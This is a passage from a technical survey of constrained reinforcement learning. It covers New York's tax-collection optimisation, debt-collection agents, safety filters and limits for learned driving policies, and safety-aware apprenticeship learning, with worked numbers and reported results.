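An hour of levies is worth $900/0.09 = $10,000, and an hour of calls about $3,571. The best plan therefore starts with 1,500 levies, which take 135 hours. The remaining 90 hours are enough for 642 calls to debtors without a warrant, so the policy calls each of these debtors with a probability of about 21%. Neither daily cap affects the plan, since all 225 hours would allow only 1,607 calls.

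If warrants are also an option but bring in nothing by themselves, a system that counted only immediate payments would never issue one. With a discount factor of 0.9 until the next decision, a warrant that certainly leads to a levy is worth 0.9 × $900 = $810. Levying all 3,000 debtors with new warrants would take 270 hours, but only 225 are available. That is enough for 2,500 debtors, or five in six, so the average warrant is worth $675. A warrant is still worth more than a call and takes a fraction of the time, so all 3,000 debtors get a warrant.

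If other cases left staff only enough of the later hours to levy half of the 3,000, a warrant would be worth $405. The best plan would then be 461 calls and 2,539 warrants, because there isn't enough time to call everyone.

The deployed system uses the population in its historical data to work out how far the staff hours will go, rather than simulating the next day in this way. The assumption of a stable mix could fail if the system issues many more warrants than the old rules did. More debtors would then compete for levies than in the historical data, and the system would overestimate the value of warrants.

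### Estimates from historical data

Abe and colleagues first evaluated the new policy, π′, on past cases in which the old policy, π, had chosen the actions. They multiplied each observed reward by π′(a | s)/π(a | s). If the old policy levied 10% of a segment and the new one would levy 30%, the reward from each levied case is multiplied by three. The estimated reward rose steadily over six rounds of learning and was well above that of the old policy.

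As written, the formula changes one action and leaves later actions to the old policy, so the estimate doesn't fully test a new sequence of warrant and levy. Abe and colleagues also had to estimate π from the data. They used Laplace estimates, which add a small count to every action so that no probability is zero. But if the old policy never took some action in a given kind of case, the data contain no outcome to reweight.

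Estimates from past records can also be wrong when something missing from the records influenced both the action and the payment. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured this error in simulated debt collection with a million loans. When hidden borrower traits affected who received which kind of contact, a standard estimate for a policy of field visits was about $57 too low on average, against a true score of $271. When the traits did not affect contact, the estimate showed no detectable error. Using only decisions that the simulator had randomised also avoided the large error, but made the uncertainty intervals about three times as wide. New York's old rules were fairly mechanical, which reduces the risk, but caseworkers may still have acted on things that the 200 features leave out.

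Abe and colleagues also tested whether the limits need to be part of the learning. They compared their method with an agent that was trained without limits and had them applied only when allocating actions. They used two data sets, one covering 22 monthly mailings by a charity and the other 68 marketing campaigns by the department store Saks Fifth Avenue. Neither included staff limits, so the researchers made some up. The constrained method did better in later rounds on both. On the charity data, its final lead was about 4% of the old policy's reward, a statistically significant difference. These tests support the method, but they involve no tax debts and use the same kind of reweighted estimate.

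### The $83 million increase

In 2010, the system's first full year, the department collected $83 million more than in 2009, a rise of 8.22%. Miller and colleagues say it did so with the same set of resources. These figures imply that the department collected about $1.01 billion in 2009. The usual yearly growth of 2 to 4% would have added $20 million to $40 million, so the rise exceeded usual growth by $43 million to $63 million. Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million.

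The share of the increase due to the system depends on how much collections would have grown without it. Miller and colleagues had good reasons to expect a weak year. Collections had already risen by 6% in 2009, partly because banks had begun to match their customers against lists of tax debtors, and the department expected that effect to fade. The call centre was also short of staff until October 2010. The department had forecast growth of only 3%, almost all of it from the new system. If collections would have barely grown without the system, as that forecast implies, then the system accounts for nearly all of the $83 million increase. If they would have grown by 6%, as in 2009, its share is about $22 million.

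New York also ran a tax amnesty from 15 January to 15 March 2010 (Flanagan, 2010, *Senator Flanagan Making Residents Aware Of State Tax Program*), just after the system went live. Miller and colleagues don't mention it. The amnesty cut penalties and interest by 80% on tax bills more than six years old and by 50% on those between three and six years old (QNS, 2010, *State gives break to get PAID*). It collected $56.5 million, according to Madhusudhan and Cohen (2011) in *Enforcement Collection Trends Through Amnesty Cycles in New Jersey*.

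It is unclear whether the $83 million includes this money. If it includes all of it, the rest of the increase is $26.5 million, or 2.6%, which is ordinary for a year. But some debtors might have paid without the amnesty, so subtracting the full amount could understate the system's effect.

The figures for individual actions are stronger evidence of better targeting, although the economy or the amnesty could have affected them too. The department issued 9% fewer warrants but collected 22% more per warrant, so total revenue from warrants rose by about 11%. Cutting only warrants that brought in nothing would have raised revenue per warrant by about 10%. Levies fell by 3%, while revenue per levy rose by 11%.

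A randomised comparison would have separated these causes. The system could already run two models side by side until one was clearly better, but neither paper reports such a test against the old rules. Because of the amnesty, the before-and-after figures are consistent with either a large or a small benefit. The investment was modest by comparison, at about $5 million in research, some of it on general-purpose components, and about $4 million from the state.

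### Whether fairness entered the objective

Abe and colleagues call tax collection a means to administer a fair taxing system, and Miller and colleagues say the new system helps the department treat taxpayers equitably. They mostly mean that staff should consider individual circumstances. Under the old process, someone who was late for the first time went through the same steps as someone who paid only when forced to.

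The objective measures only money, and fairness enters only where one of the 300 rules happens to protect a debtor. Raising revenue and treating debtors fairly often call for the same action. In one published segment, people who had paid substantial tax the previous year, 82% were to receive only a letter. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in a short summary published under the same title as the 2010 paper, report that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced warrants or levies.

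But maximising revenue can also produce treatment that is hard to call equitable. IBM's Shaun Barry told Government Technology that pursuing a business that owes $100,000 may be less efficient than pursuing one that owes $10,000, for instance if the larger debtor has no money left. In another of the published segments, 201 taxpayers were to move to a district office, where they could face a field visit, while 1,424 others were to face no action. The district offices had limited capacity, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two groups.

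A fairness requirement would have fitted into the linear program. Suppose the department wanted the levy rate in region 1 to exceed that in region 2 by at most two percentage points. The region sizes N₁ and N₂ are fixed when the system allocates actions, so the condition on the numbers of levies, M₁ and M₂, is

M₁/N₁ − M₂/N₂ ≤ 0.02,

which is linear. Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Next Best Action*, include a similar condition in a constrained MDP for the ride-hailing company Lyft, where every group of customers must receive at least a set share of each type of offer. The solution also gives a shadow price for each limit, which is the long-term value that the company would gain by relaxing it by one unit. A tax department could use such a price to see what a fairness rule costs in revenue.

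Fairness would require a convex MDP only if the designer measured it nonlinearly, for example by subtracting the squared difference between two levy rates from the revenue. New York's system has no such measure. Its goal is a cumulative reward, its limits on hours and numbers are linear, and its legal rules remove individual actions, so a constrained MDP was enough. The paper supports the claim that agents in finance work under limits, although most of these limits protect staff time rather than safety. It does not support the claim that the agents' goals are something other than sums of rewards.

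### Later work on debt and lending

Lenders have since tried reinforcement learning on several related problems, but its use in banking remains limited, according to Bousoulas and Grassitelli of Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg (*AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, 2025). One system in use sets discounts for people who settle overdue debts with a large financial institution. Its goal is to recover as much debt as possible while keeping negotiation costs low (*Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing*, 2025).

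Such systems often treat harm to the customer as a deduction from the reward. *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* subtracts an amount for the future profit a bank loses when a customer leaves. In that study, standard Q-learning generally did worse than the existing rules, and a more cautious version did about as well as the rules.

In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a language model, DebtGPT, to negotiate debt repayment. The reward is a weighted sum of the creditor's financial result and the quality of the conversation for the debtor. With fixed weights, a good enough repayment deal can make up for disrespectful treatment. A limit on disrespectful treatment would stop a good deal from making up for treatment beyond the limit, and it could still be linear.

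The Lyft study's method is closest to New York's. It allocates ride coupons using only eight customer states and two actions, so Ramachandiran and colleagues can solve the full linear program, including the flow equations. They set the occupancy of forbidden state-action pairs to zero, which has the same effect as New York's lists of permitted actions. Under the company's past coupon budget, they estimate that the best policy would increase long-term customer value by 19% over past practice and by 8% over a policy that considers only the current week. Both estimates come from historical data, and the researchers leave a live test to future work.

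Evidence that planning ahead helps in debt collection comes mainly from simulation. In *DECODE*, Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026) found that planning six months ahead instead of one raised the scores of two otherwise unchanged programs by 15 to 17 percentage points, where 100% is the best possible result. They had chosen the simulated environment partly because planning ahead mattered there, so the gain for a real lender could be much smaller.

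## Rare crashes in driving: penalties, average limits and safety filters

New York's tax department could plan its staff hours as averages because a day when phone calls run a little long does no lasting harm. A car that learns to drive, however, has to avoid crashes, which are disastrous and very rare. A penalty in the reward and a limit on the average cost both handle such events badly.

### A penalty for one crash in a million

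Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that learns to overtake. A run without a crash earns a total reward between −1 and 1, higher for a smooth, completed manoeuvre and lower for staying behind. A run with a crash earns −r, where r is a penalty the designer has to choose. If a crash has probability p, crashes lower the average reward by about pr.

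Suppose a cautious policy has an average reward of 0.8 and never crashes, while a bolder one averages 0.9 on its crash-free runs but crashes once in a million runs. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the bolder policy's average by only 0.001, so the learner still prefers it. The learner prefers the cautious policy only if the penalty exceeds about 100,000. In general, if a crash has probability p, the penalty r has to be on the order of 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want it to be much larger, so that no gain in ordinary driving can make up for a crash.

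A large crash penalty gives a run's total reward a high variance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a crash has probability p and penalty r, the variance is at least about pr² once r reaches 1/p. If p is one in a million and r is one million, the variance is about one million, compared with at most 1 for crash-free runs. Estimating a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1 would then take about 100 million runs, compared with at most 100 without crashes. If r were ten million, it would take 10 billion runs.

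A learner that updates its policy after every 10,000 runs would find no crash in 99% of these batches, so the penalty would have no effect on those updates. In a batch with one crash, the average reward would drop by 100. The update would discourage everything the car did in the crashed run, including actions that had nothing to do with the crash. A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the learner expected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

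The argument assumes that crashes are as rare in training as on the road. A simulator can produce dangerous situations more often and correct for this afterwards, but the correction requires knowing how common those situations are on the road. A designer can also penalise near misses, which helps to the extent that near misses predict crashes. An untrained policy also crashes often, so the training signal from crashes is strong at first and fades as the policy improves. These replies weaken the argument when the crash rate is one in a million, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are concerned with a rate of one in a billion.

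Replacing the cumulative reward with a concave function of the occupancy measure λ would not help, because the learner would still have to estimate from sampled runs the tiny share of λ that falls on crashes.

### Hard limits outside the learned policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore keep the hard limits out of the learned part. A neural network learns by reinforcement to choose what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A trajectory planner, which does not learn, turns the Desires into a path of ten points, a tenth of a second apart.

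The planner looks for the path with the lowest cost, and the Desires determine the cost. If the Desire is to give way, for example, the car should reach the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle, and a gap of only 0.2 seconds adds a cost of 0.3. The planner may accept that cost for a better speed, but it must reject any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. A bad Desire, such as going ahead of a driver who will not yield, should therefore end in a missed merge instead of a crash, and the network can learn from ordinary rewards without a million-point penalty.

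This protection depends on accurate predictions of where other vehicles will be and on the planner's time horizon. The ten points cover one second, but a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. A path that is clear for one second can therefore still lead to a position where a crash is unavoidable. To prevent this, the learned part would have to slow the car earlier, or the planner would need a longer horizon.

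Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from two sides and some on each side must cross to the other. One attempt takes about 250 decisions, and the noise in learning also grows with that number, so they arranged the choices in a hierarchy that let the network learn some of them from episodes of only 20 to 30 steps. The network first imitated human drivers, then practised in a simulator against copies of itself. The researchers present their results as videos, which they call a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and give no crash rate.

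Their goal is still an average reward, but the reward can be any score for a whole run, not only a sum over steps. In the merge, it covers success, smoothness and the comfort of other road users. Such a score can depend on the order of events, which λ does not record, so this generalisation differs from the one in convex MDPs. They also write that "convex-based approaches are not applicable" to their problem, but they mean methods that need limits to be linear in the policy's parameters, whereas convex MDPs need convexity only in λ. The objection still matters in practice, because traffic has far too many states for anyone to solve for λ directly.

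### What an average limit permits

A constrained MDP replaces the penalty with a limit on expected cost. Suppose that touching a lane line has a cost of 1, a severe crash has a cost of one million, and the average cost per trip may not exceed 1. A car that touches a line once per trip and never crashes has an average cost of 1. So does a car that never touches a line but has a severe crash on one trip in a million. Both satisfy the limit, so the choice between them depends only on which earns the higher reward.

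The designer can fix this example within the linear theory by setting one limit for lane lines and a much stricter one for crashes. But the crash limit is still an average over situations. If it allows one crash per million trips, and the car meets thick fog on one trip in 10,000, the car may crash on 1% of its foggy trips and still meet the limit, as long as it never crashes on the others. The limit is also hard to check, because measuring a crash rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes some 100 million trips. This is the statistical problem with the penalty in a different form.

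Benchmarks often pool costs in this way. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assign a cost of 1 both for hitting another object and for leaving the lane. One of the methods they compare often leaves the lane to avoid a collision, which is usually the right choice, but the cost function gives both events the same cost. An average cost of 1 per run could therefore mean a crash in every run or no crashes at all.

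### Stricter limits during learning

Several methods keep a cumulative reward, usually for progress or speed, and tighten the limit instead. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), some of them at the self-driving company Nuro, do this in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*. They require the expected future cost to stay below a ceiling ε from every state and action that the policy can reach, however rarely. A crash risk of 1% in fog then breaks the limit, even if fog hardly affects the overall average.

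The constraint on each state is still deliberately set on expected cost. When two cars meet at a narrow corridor, entering is always riskier than yielding because the other driver may do something unexpected. Banning every risky state would therefore stop the car from ever entering, so the constraint allows a small expected cost, which lets the car learn to negotiate.

However, constrained convex MDPs assume that the set of permitted λ is convex, and under this limit it is not, because the average of two permitted λ can be forbidden. Suppose a route has two possible shortcuts, each with a crash risk of ε. One policy takes only the first and another takes only the second, so both respect the limit. If the state at the second shortcut does not record whether the car took the first, averaging the two occupancy measures gives a policy that takes each shortcut half the time, independently. Once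 this policy has chosen the first shortcut, its expected number of crashes is about 1.5ε, which exceeds the limit.

Objective Suppression, an algorithm by Zhou and colleagues, only approximates the limit. It multiplies the learning signal from the task reward by exp(−κq), where q is the total predicted risk and κ sets the strength. With κ = 3, a predicted risk of 0.5 reduces the weight of the task reward to 22%, and a separate term pushes the policy away from the risk. The network that predicts risk learns from visited states, so a situation that almost never occurs in training still contributes very little.

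Zhou and colleagues combined their algorithm with Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a second learned policy takes over when the predicted risk is high. The average results per run in Safe Bench, a set of simulated driving scenarios, were as follows.

| Method | Collisions | Lane departures | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.55 | 63.0 | 159 |
| Recovery RL | 0.24 | 33.4 | 125 |
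| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 0.078 | 13.0 | 83 |

The combined method cut collisions by two thirds compared with Recovery RL alone, but it earned a third less task reward, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. Because a collision ends the run, a collision figure of 0.078 means that about one run in 13 ends in a crash.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant on Nuro's own driving data, which cover thousands of miles. The variant improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone, and the cars travelled further. Nuro then used the method on a fleet of real vehicles, where they report that performance matched the simulation. They give no mileage or crash count for the fleet, so the deployment shows that Nuro trusted the method enough to put it on the road, but not how safe it was there.

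Hu and colleagues add a short-term limit to the usual limit on expected cost. In every stretch of five steps, the car should stay within states that satisfy rules on speed, heading and the time left before a collision. A network learns to predict whether the next stretch will comply. Both limits are enforced only through penalty weights that rise during training whenever the car breaks the limits, so the car can still take a forbidden action.

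In the MetaDrive simulator, on 20 road maps that the car had not seen in training, the method of Hu and colleagues reached the destination in 91% of runs at an average cost of 1.31. An agent trained without limits, using the standard algorithm PPO, reached it in 71% of runs at a cost of 15.25. The rival with the closest cost averaged 1.57, a difference well within the spread between test groups, but it reached the destination in only 27% of runs. A low cost can therefore come from a car that rarely reaches its destination. At roundabouts and intersections, Hu and colleagues' method had slightly higher costs than another rival, partly because other vehicles ran into the car while it waited to yield.

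Some limits are simple enough to enforce by removing actions. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) does this for lane changes on a motorway. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If unsafe actions are blocked only while driving, and not while these values are being learned, the values include rewards that the car can never receive.

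Kalweit and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree. One branch leads safely to a reward of 2. The other leads either to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state or safely to a reward of 1. An agent that learned without the safety limit chooses the second branch to reach the 3, but the limit then blocks the unsafe state and it gets only 1. If the learning update considers only safe actions, the agent learns that the second branch is worth 1 and takes the first. New York's system applied its limits during learning for the same reason.

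The simulated car could stay in its lane or move left or right, and its reward depended only on how close it came to a desired speed. A conventional controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. There were three limits:

- The car could not change lanes when a prediction of the traffic showed the change to be unsafe, and it could not leave the road.
- It had to keep right when it had at least ten seconds of free road both in its own lane and in the lane to the right.
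- It could make at most two lane changes in ten seconds, according to a learned forecast of its own behaviour.

Kalweit and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it in the traffic simulator SUMO with 20 to 80 vehicles. Their own method was the only one that met all the limits at every step, and it also kept the car close to the desired speed. They tried 50 settings of the penalty weights for each of two penalty methods, and every setting produced either a fast car with many violations or a slow one with few. The agent whose actions were blocked only while driving, not during training, never changed lanes.

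These results provide little evidence about crashes, though, because the safety check was also on for the penalty methods. Their violations therefore all concerned comfort and keeping right. The experiment shows that penalty methods have difficulty following traffic rules even when an explicit check handles safety.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained their agent on about 20,000 transitions from HighD, a set of 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways. They tested this agent only in simulation, where it did as well as the simulator-trained agent in light traffic (20 to 40 vehicles) but worse with 50 or more vehicles.

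### The safety filter of Fisac and colleagues

Blocking an unsafe action works only if a safe one is left. A car heading for a wall 20 metres away at 20 metres per second has no safe action, so the filter has to act earlier. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by computing in advance the states from which a machine can still avoid failure forever. Ying and colleagues cite this paper for driving and date it to 2018.

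Their method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues explain as a game in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). The controller tries to keep the machine from failing, while an imaginary opponent tries to make it fail by choosing every disturbance within given bounds. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from failure, with negative values once failure has occurred. The value V(x) is the lowest l that the machine ever reaches from x if both sides play as well as possible. Solving a partial differential equation gives V, and the safe set is all states where V is at least zero.

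While V(x) is above zero, the safety filter lets the learned policy take any action. Otherwise, the filter takes over and applies the action that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. This rule does not depend on how the policy learns or what its objective is.

A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second needs at least 25 metres to stop if its brakes always deliver 8 m/s². If a wet road may reduce this deceleration by up to 2 m/s², the safe distance grows to 33 metres, and the filter brakes 8 metres earlier even on dry days. Ignoring the wet road gives the learner more freedom, but if the filter starts braking at 25 metres and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

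Fisac and colleagues reduce this conflict by learning the size of the disturbance. They fit a Gaussian process to the differences between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that here estimates the disturbance at every state, with an uncertainty that is small near past measurements and large elsewhere. They then use the 95% interval at each state as the new bound on the disturbance and recompute the safe set.

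Recomputing can take seconds or minutes, so a faster check runs in between. It uses each new measurement to update the probability that the true disturbance in the current state lies within the assumed bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over even inside the safe set. The filter can still fail, because the 95% applies to each state separately and the fast check covers only the current state. A hard limit enforced by such a filter holds as long as the model's error stays within the assumed bounds wherever the filter relies on them.

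All the experiments used a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, not a car. The researchers modelled only its height and vertical speed. It had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while learning to follow a changing target height.

In the first experiment, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learned controller got the quadrotor to climb, and after a minute the quadrotor roughly followed the target, without ever having crashed. However, the filter slowed the learning, because data recorded while the filter was in control did not show what the learned controller's own commands would have done.

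The second experiment started with a cautious bound on the disturbances and replaced it after 10 seconds of flight. The new safe set was too large because it was based on so little data. The fast check detected that the disturbances were close to the bound and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, a third safe set, between the first two in size, allowed normal flight again.

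In the third experiment, a fan on the floor began blowing at the quadrotor after about 45 seconds. The model did not include the fan. With the fast check, the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air. Without it, the quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly, even though the filter was active and its bound had been more than sufficient for normal flight.

The paper is good evidence that a learning machine can respect a hard limit from its first second, and that the guarantee depends on checking the model. The learner has an ordinary tracking task, and a separate controller enforces the limit at every step. The limit is not an average or a function of λ that the learner has to satisfy, so the paper does not support using a constrained convex MDP in driving.

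### What filters cost

Extending the method from a quadrotor's height to street driving is difficult because, as Bansal and colleagues explain, the computation needed to solve the equation for V on a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points. A car and two neighbouring cars, with four variables each, would need 10²⁴. Researchers have split some larger systems into parts, including a quadrotor with ten variables, but this requires the parts to be loosely connected, and cars in dense traffic constantly react to each other.

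The opponent in the game is also a poor model of other drivers. If the filter's designers assume that every nearby driver may try to cause a collision, hardly any state in city traffic is safe and the car can barely move. They can assume normal behavior instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds if any driver behaves abnormally.

For this reason, newer filters for driving tend to use simpler conditions that a computer can check many times a second. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use a control barrier function, which measures the margin to a collision and lets it shrink by at most a set fraction per step. The filter changes the learned action as little as possible to meet this limit. They write that such filters brake too early and yield too often when the fraction is fixed, because the filters restrict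 a policy's good decisions as much as its bad ones.

The paper's own filter adapts to how reliable the policy seems. Five networks estimate the outcome of an action, and the filter becomes stricter when their estimates disagree more or the bad outcomes vary more. Another network corrects errors in the filter's predictions. The policy maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), rather than a cumulative reward. This goal is also not a concave function of λ, because two agents with the same λ can have very different worst runs.

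Li and colleagues simulated an intersection without traffic lights. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a stalled run is one in which the car ran out of time.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Stalled runs | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
| Penalty weight adjusted in training | 12.4% | 13.1% | 7.6 m/s |
| Filter with a linear model of safety | 22.5% | 0.2% | 8.9 m/s |
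| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 42.0% | 6.5 m/s |
| Adaptive filter with CVaR | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |

Recovery RL was so cautious that it stalled in 42% of runs. The filter with a linear model was no safer than no filter, because it approximated the danger too inaccurately. The adaptive version had far fewer violations, but it made the car 14% slower than the collision penalty alone. In a harder test with denser traffic and left turns, violations fell from 35.3% to 7.9%, and the car was 23% slower. Part of the gain may come from the CVaR goal rather than the filter.

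The filtered car still broke a limit in about one run in 22. Its filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and the network that corrects this assumption learned from the same simulator. The adaptation also gives up the strict guarantee, because the filter adds slack to its condition when the policy seems reliable, and that slack can let a margin of zero become negative. The filter is therefore most lenient when the policy shows little uncertainty, even if the policy is wrong.

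## Imitating an expert driver within a safety limit

The driving systems described so far learned mainly from rewards written by a designer. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that anyone could write a good reward for driving. A driver balances speed against the distance to the car ahead, the safety of pedestrians, the choice of lane and much else. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they were not confident that they could weight these aims exactly. Showing a learner how to drive is easier, so they replaced the reward with an expert's demonstrations. Of all the goals in driving, imitation is the strongest candidate for one that is not a sum of rewards.

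### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

m(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

The policy's cumulative reward is then w · m(π). If m(π) is within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations, m_E, the policy's and the expert's cumulative rewards differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without identifying the expert's reward function.

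The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, works as follows.

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and call them m̄.
2. Set w = m_E − m̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s), and compute its feature expectations m.
4. Replace m̄ with the point nearest to m_E on the line through m̄ and m, then return to step 2.

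The reward in the next round is positive for features the expert shows more often than the learner and negative for features the expert shows less often. The point m̄ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far, so an agent can again reproduce it by drawing a stored policy at random for each run.

In one version of the fast-or-slow problem, the expert goes fast 40% of the time, and the features are the shares of time spent fast and slow. If the first policy always goes slow, w is +0.4 for fast steps and −0.4 for slow ones, so the next policy always goes fast. The expert's average lies on the line between the averages of these two policies, so the algorithm stops. The resulting mix of the two policies matches the expert's average exactly, but each run is either all fast or all slow.

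Abbeel and Ng prove that with n features the number of rounds grows at most like n/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. They also prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, which is about 19,000 for 15 features, γ = 0.9, an ε of one tenth of the largest possible total and a 95% probability of success. In practice far fewer can be enough. On a 128 × 128 grid, the learner came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations.

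### Five driving styles on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The car drove at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately dangerous, for two minutes each. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked one of the learned policies by inspection.

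| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, expert | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

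The method copied the dangerous styles as readily as the safe ones. In the first row, the expert had no collisions and the learner had a few, but a gap of 0.01 percentage points hardly affects the distance between their feature expectations. The learner's share of time in the left lane was off by four percentage points, which affects that distance far more, even though it matters far less to a passenger.

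### A distance is not a sum of rewards

Feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure λ, and if every state-action pair has its own feature, matching the expert's feature expectations means matching the expert's occupancy measure λ_E. The distance between λ and λ_E is convex, because the midpoint of two occupancy measures is never further from λ_E than the two are on average, so minimising this distance is a convex MDP. For the fast-or-slow agent, the score is −(p − 0.4)². No fixed reward can replace this score, because its only peak is at p = 0.4, between the two ends of p's range.

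Abbeel and Ng's expert may well be maximising an ordinary cumulative reward, but the learner doesn't know that reward, so its goal becomes nonlinear. In each round of the projection method, the weights w are the gradient of −½‖m̄ − m_E‖², which makes the method a case of the changing reward that Zahavy and colleagues later described for convex MDPs. Abbeel and Ng suggested in 2004 that one could work directly with visit rates and constrain them.

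Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's earlier policies. Adversarial imitation trains a neural network as this classifier and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. The best possible classifier assigns a state-action pair to the expert with probability λ_E/(λ_E + λ). If the expert goes fast 40% of the time and the learner 80%, it assigns a fast step to the expert with probability 1/3 and a slow one with probability 3/4, so the learner slows down. When the two occupancy measures are equal, every probability is 1/2.

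Behavioural cloning is a simpler method that trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, ignoring where those actions lead. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) note in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that adversarial methods can in principle avoid the resulting errors because they match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

### How a faithful copy becomes dangerous

Imitation can produce an unsafe policy even when every demonstration is safe. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), which Ying and colleagues cite for safe imitation, gives an example in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a 20% chance of moving at random at each step. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps. Zhou and Li trained the learner on 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided the area, so they must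 have left out the expert's failures. The policy learned with Abbeel and Ng's method had an 82.6% chance of entering the unsafe area.

The demonstrations showed where the goal was, but not which of the rarely visited cells were unsafe, so the inferred reward did not distinguish between safe and unsafe ones. Demonstrations by human experts also lack this information when they include only successes. Expert drivers, for example, do not crash deliberately to show a learner what to avoid.

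Behavioural cloning also lets errors compound. A small steering error takes the car to a position the expert never occupied, where the next error is likely to be larger. *OPTED* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving models, starts from this problem.

Choosing a different distance helps only partly. If the learner spends 0.1% of its time in a dangerous state that the expert never enters, that state adds one millionth to the squared distance. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the learner to the expert, another measure of the difference between distributions, becomes infinite in this case. But it also becomes infinite if the learner visits any harmless state missing from the demonstrations.

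### Checking every policy before accepting it

Zhou and Li therefore state the safety requirement separately, in a formal language for probabilities of events over time called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For the grid, the requirement is

P≤0.2 [ true U≤64 unsafe ],

which means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps must be at most 20%. The word "true" indicates that the states before the unsafe one may be anything.

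A model checker, a program that verifies such statements, then computes this probability from the policy and the known transition probabilities, so it can find the danger without any run having to fail. It can work backwards, starting with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. It then replaces each safe state's value with the average value of the states that may follow it, and repeats this step 64 times.

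If the probability is too high, another program produces a counterexample, a set of paths to unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit. If the limit is 5% and three such paths have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, the counterexample needs all three, because the two most likely total exactly 5%. Counterexamples provide examples of failure, which the demonstrations lack.

The learner chooses reward weights that separate its policies from the counterexamples as well as from the expert. Let m_cex be the feature expectations of a counterexample, and let π and π′ be safe policies found earlier. The weights w maximise

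b w · (m_E − m(π)) + (1 − b) w · (m(π′) − m_cex)

in the worst case over these policies and counterexamples. At b = 1 this is ordinary apprenticeship learning, and a lower b gives more importance to avoiding failures. The search starts with b = 1 and a policy already known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell. Whenever a new policy fails the check, b falls. Whenever one passes, the current b becomes the new lower bound and b returns to 1. The search ends when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or b has almost reached its lower bound.

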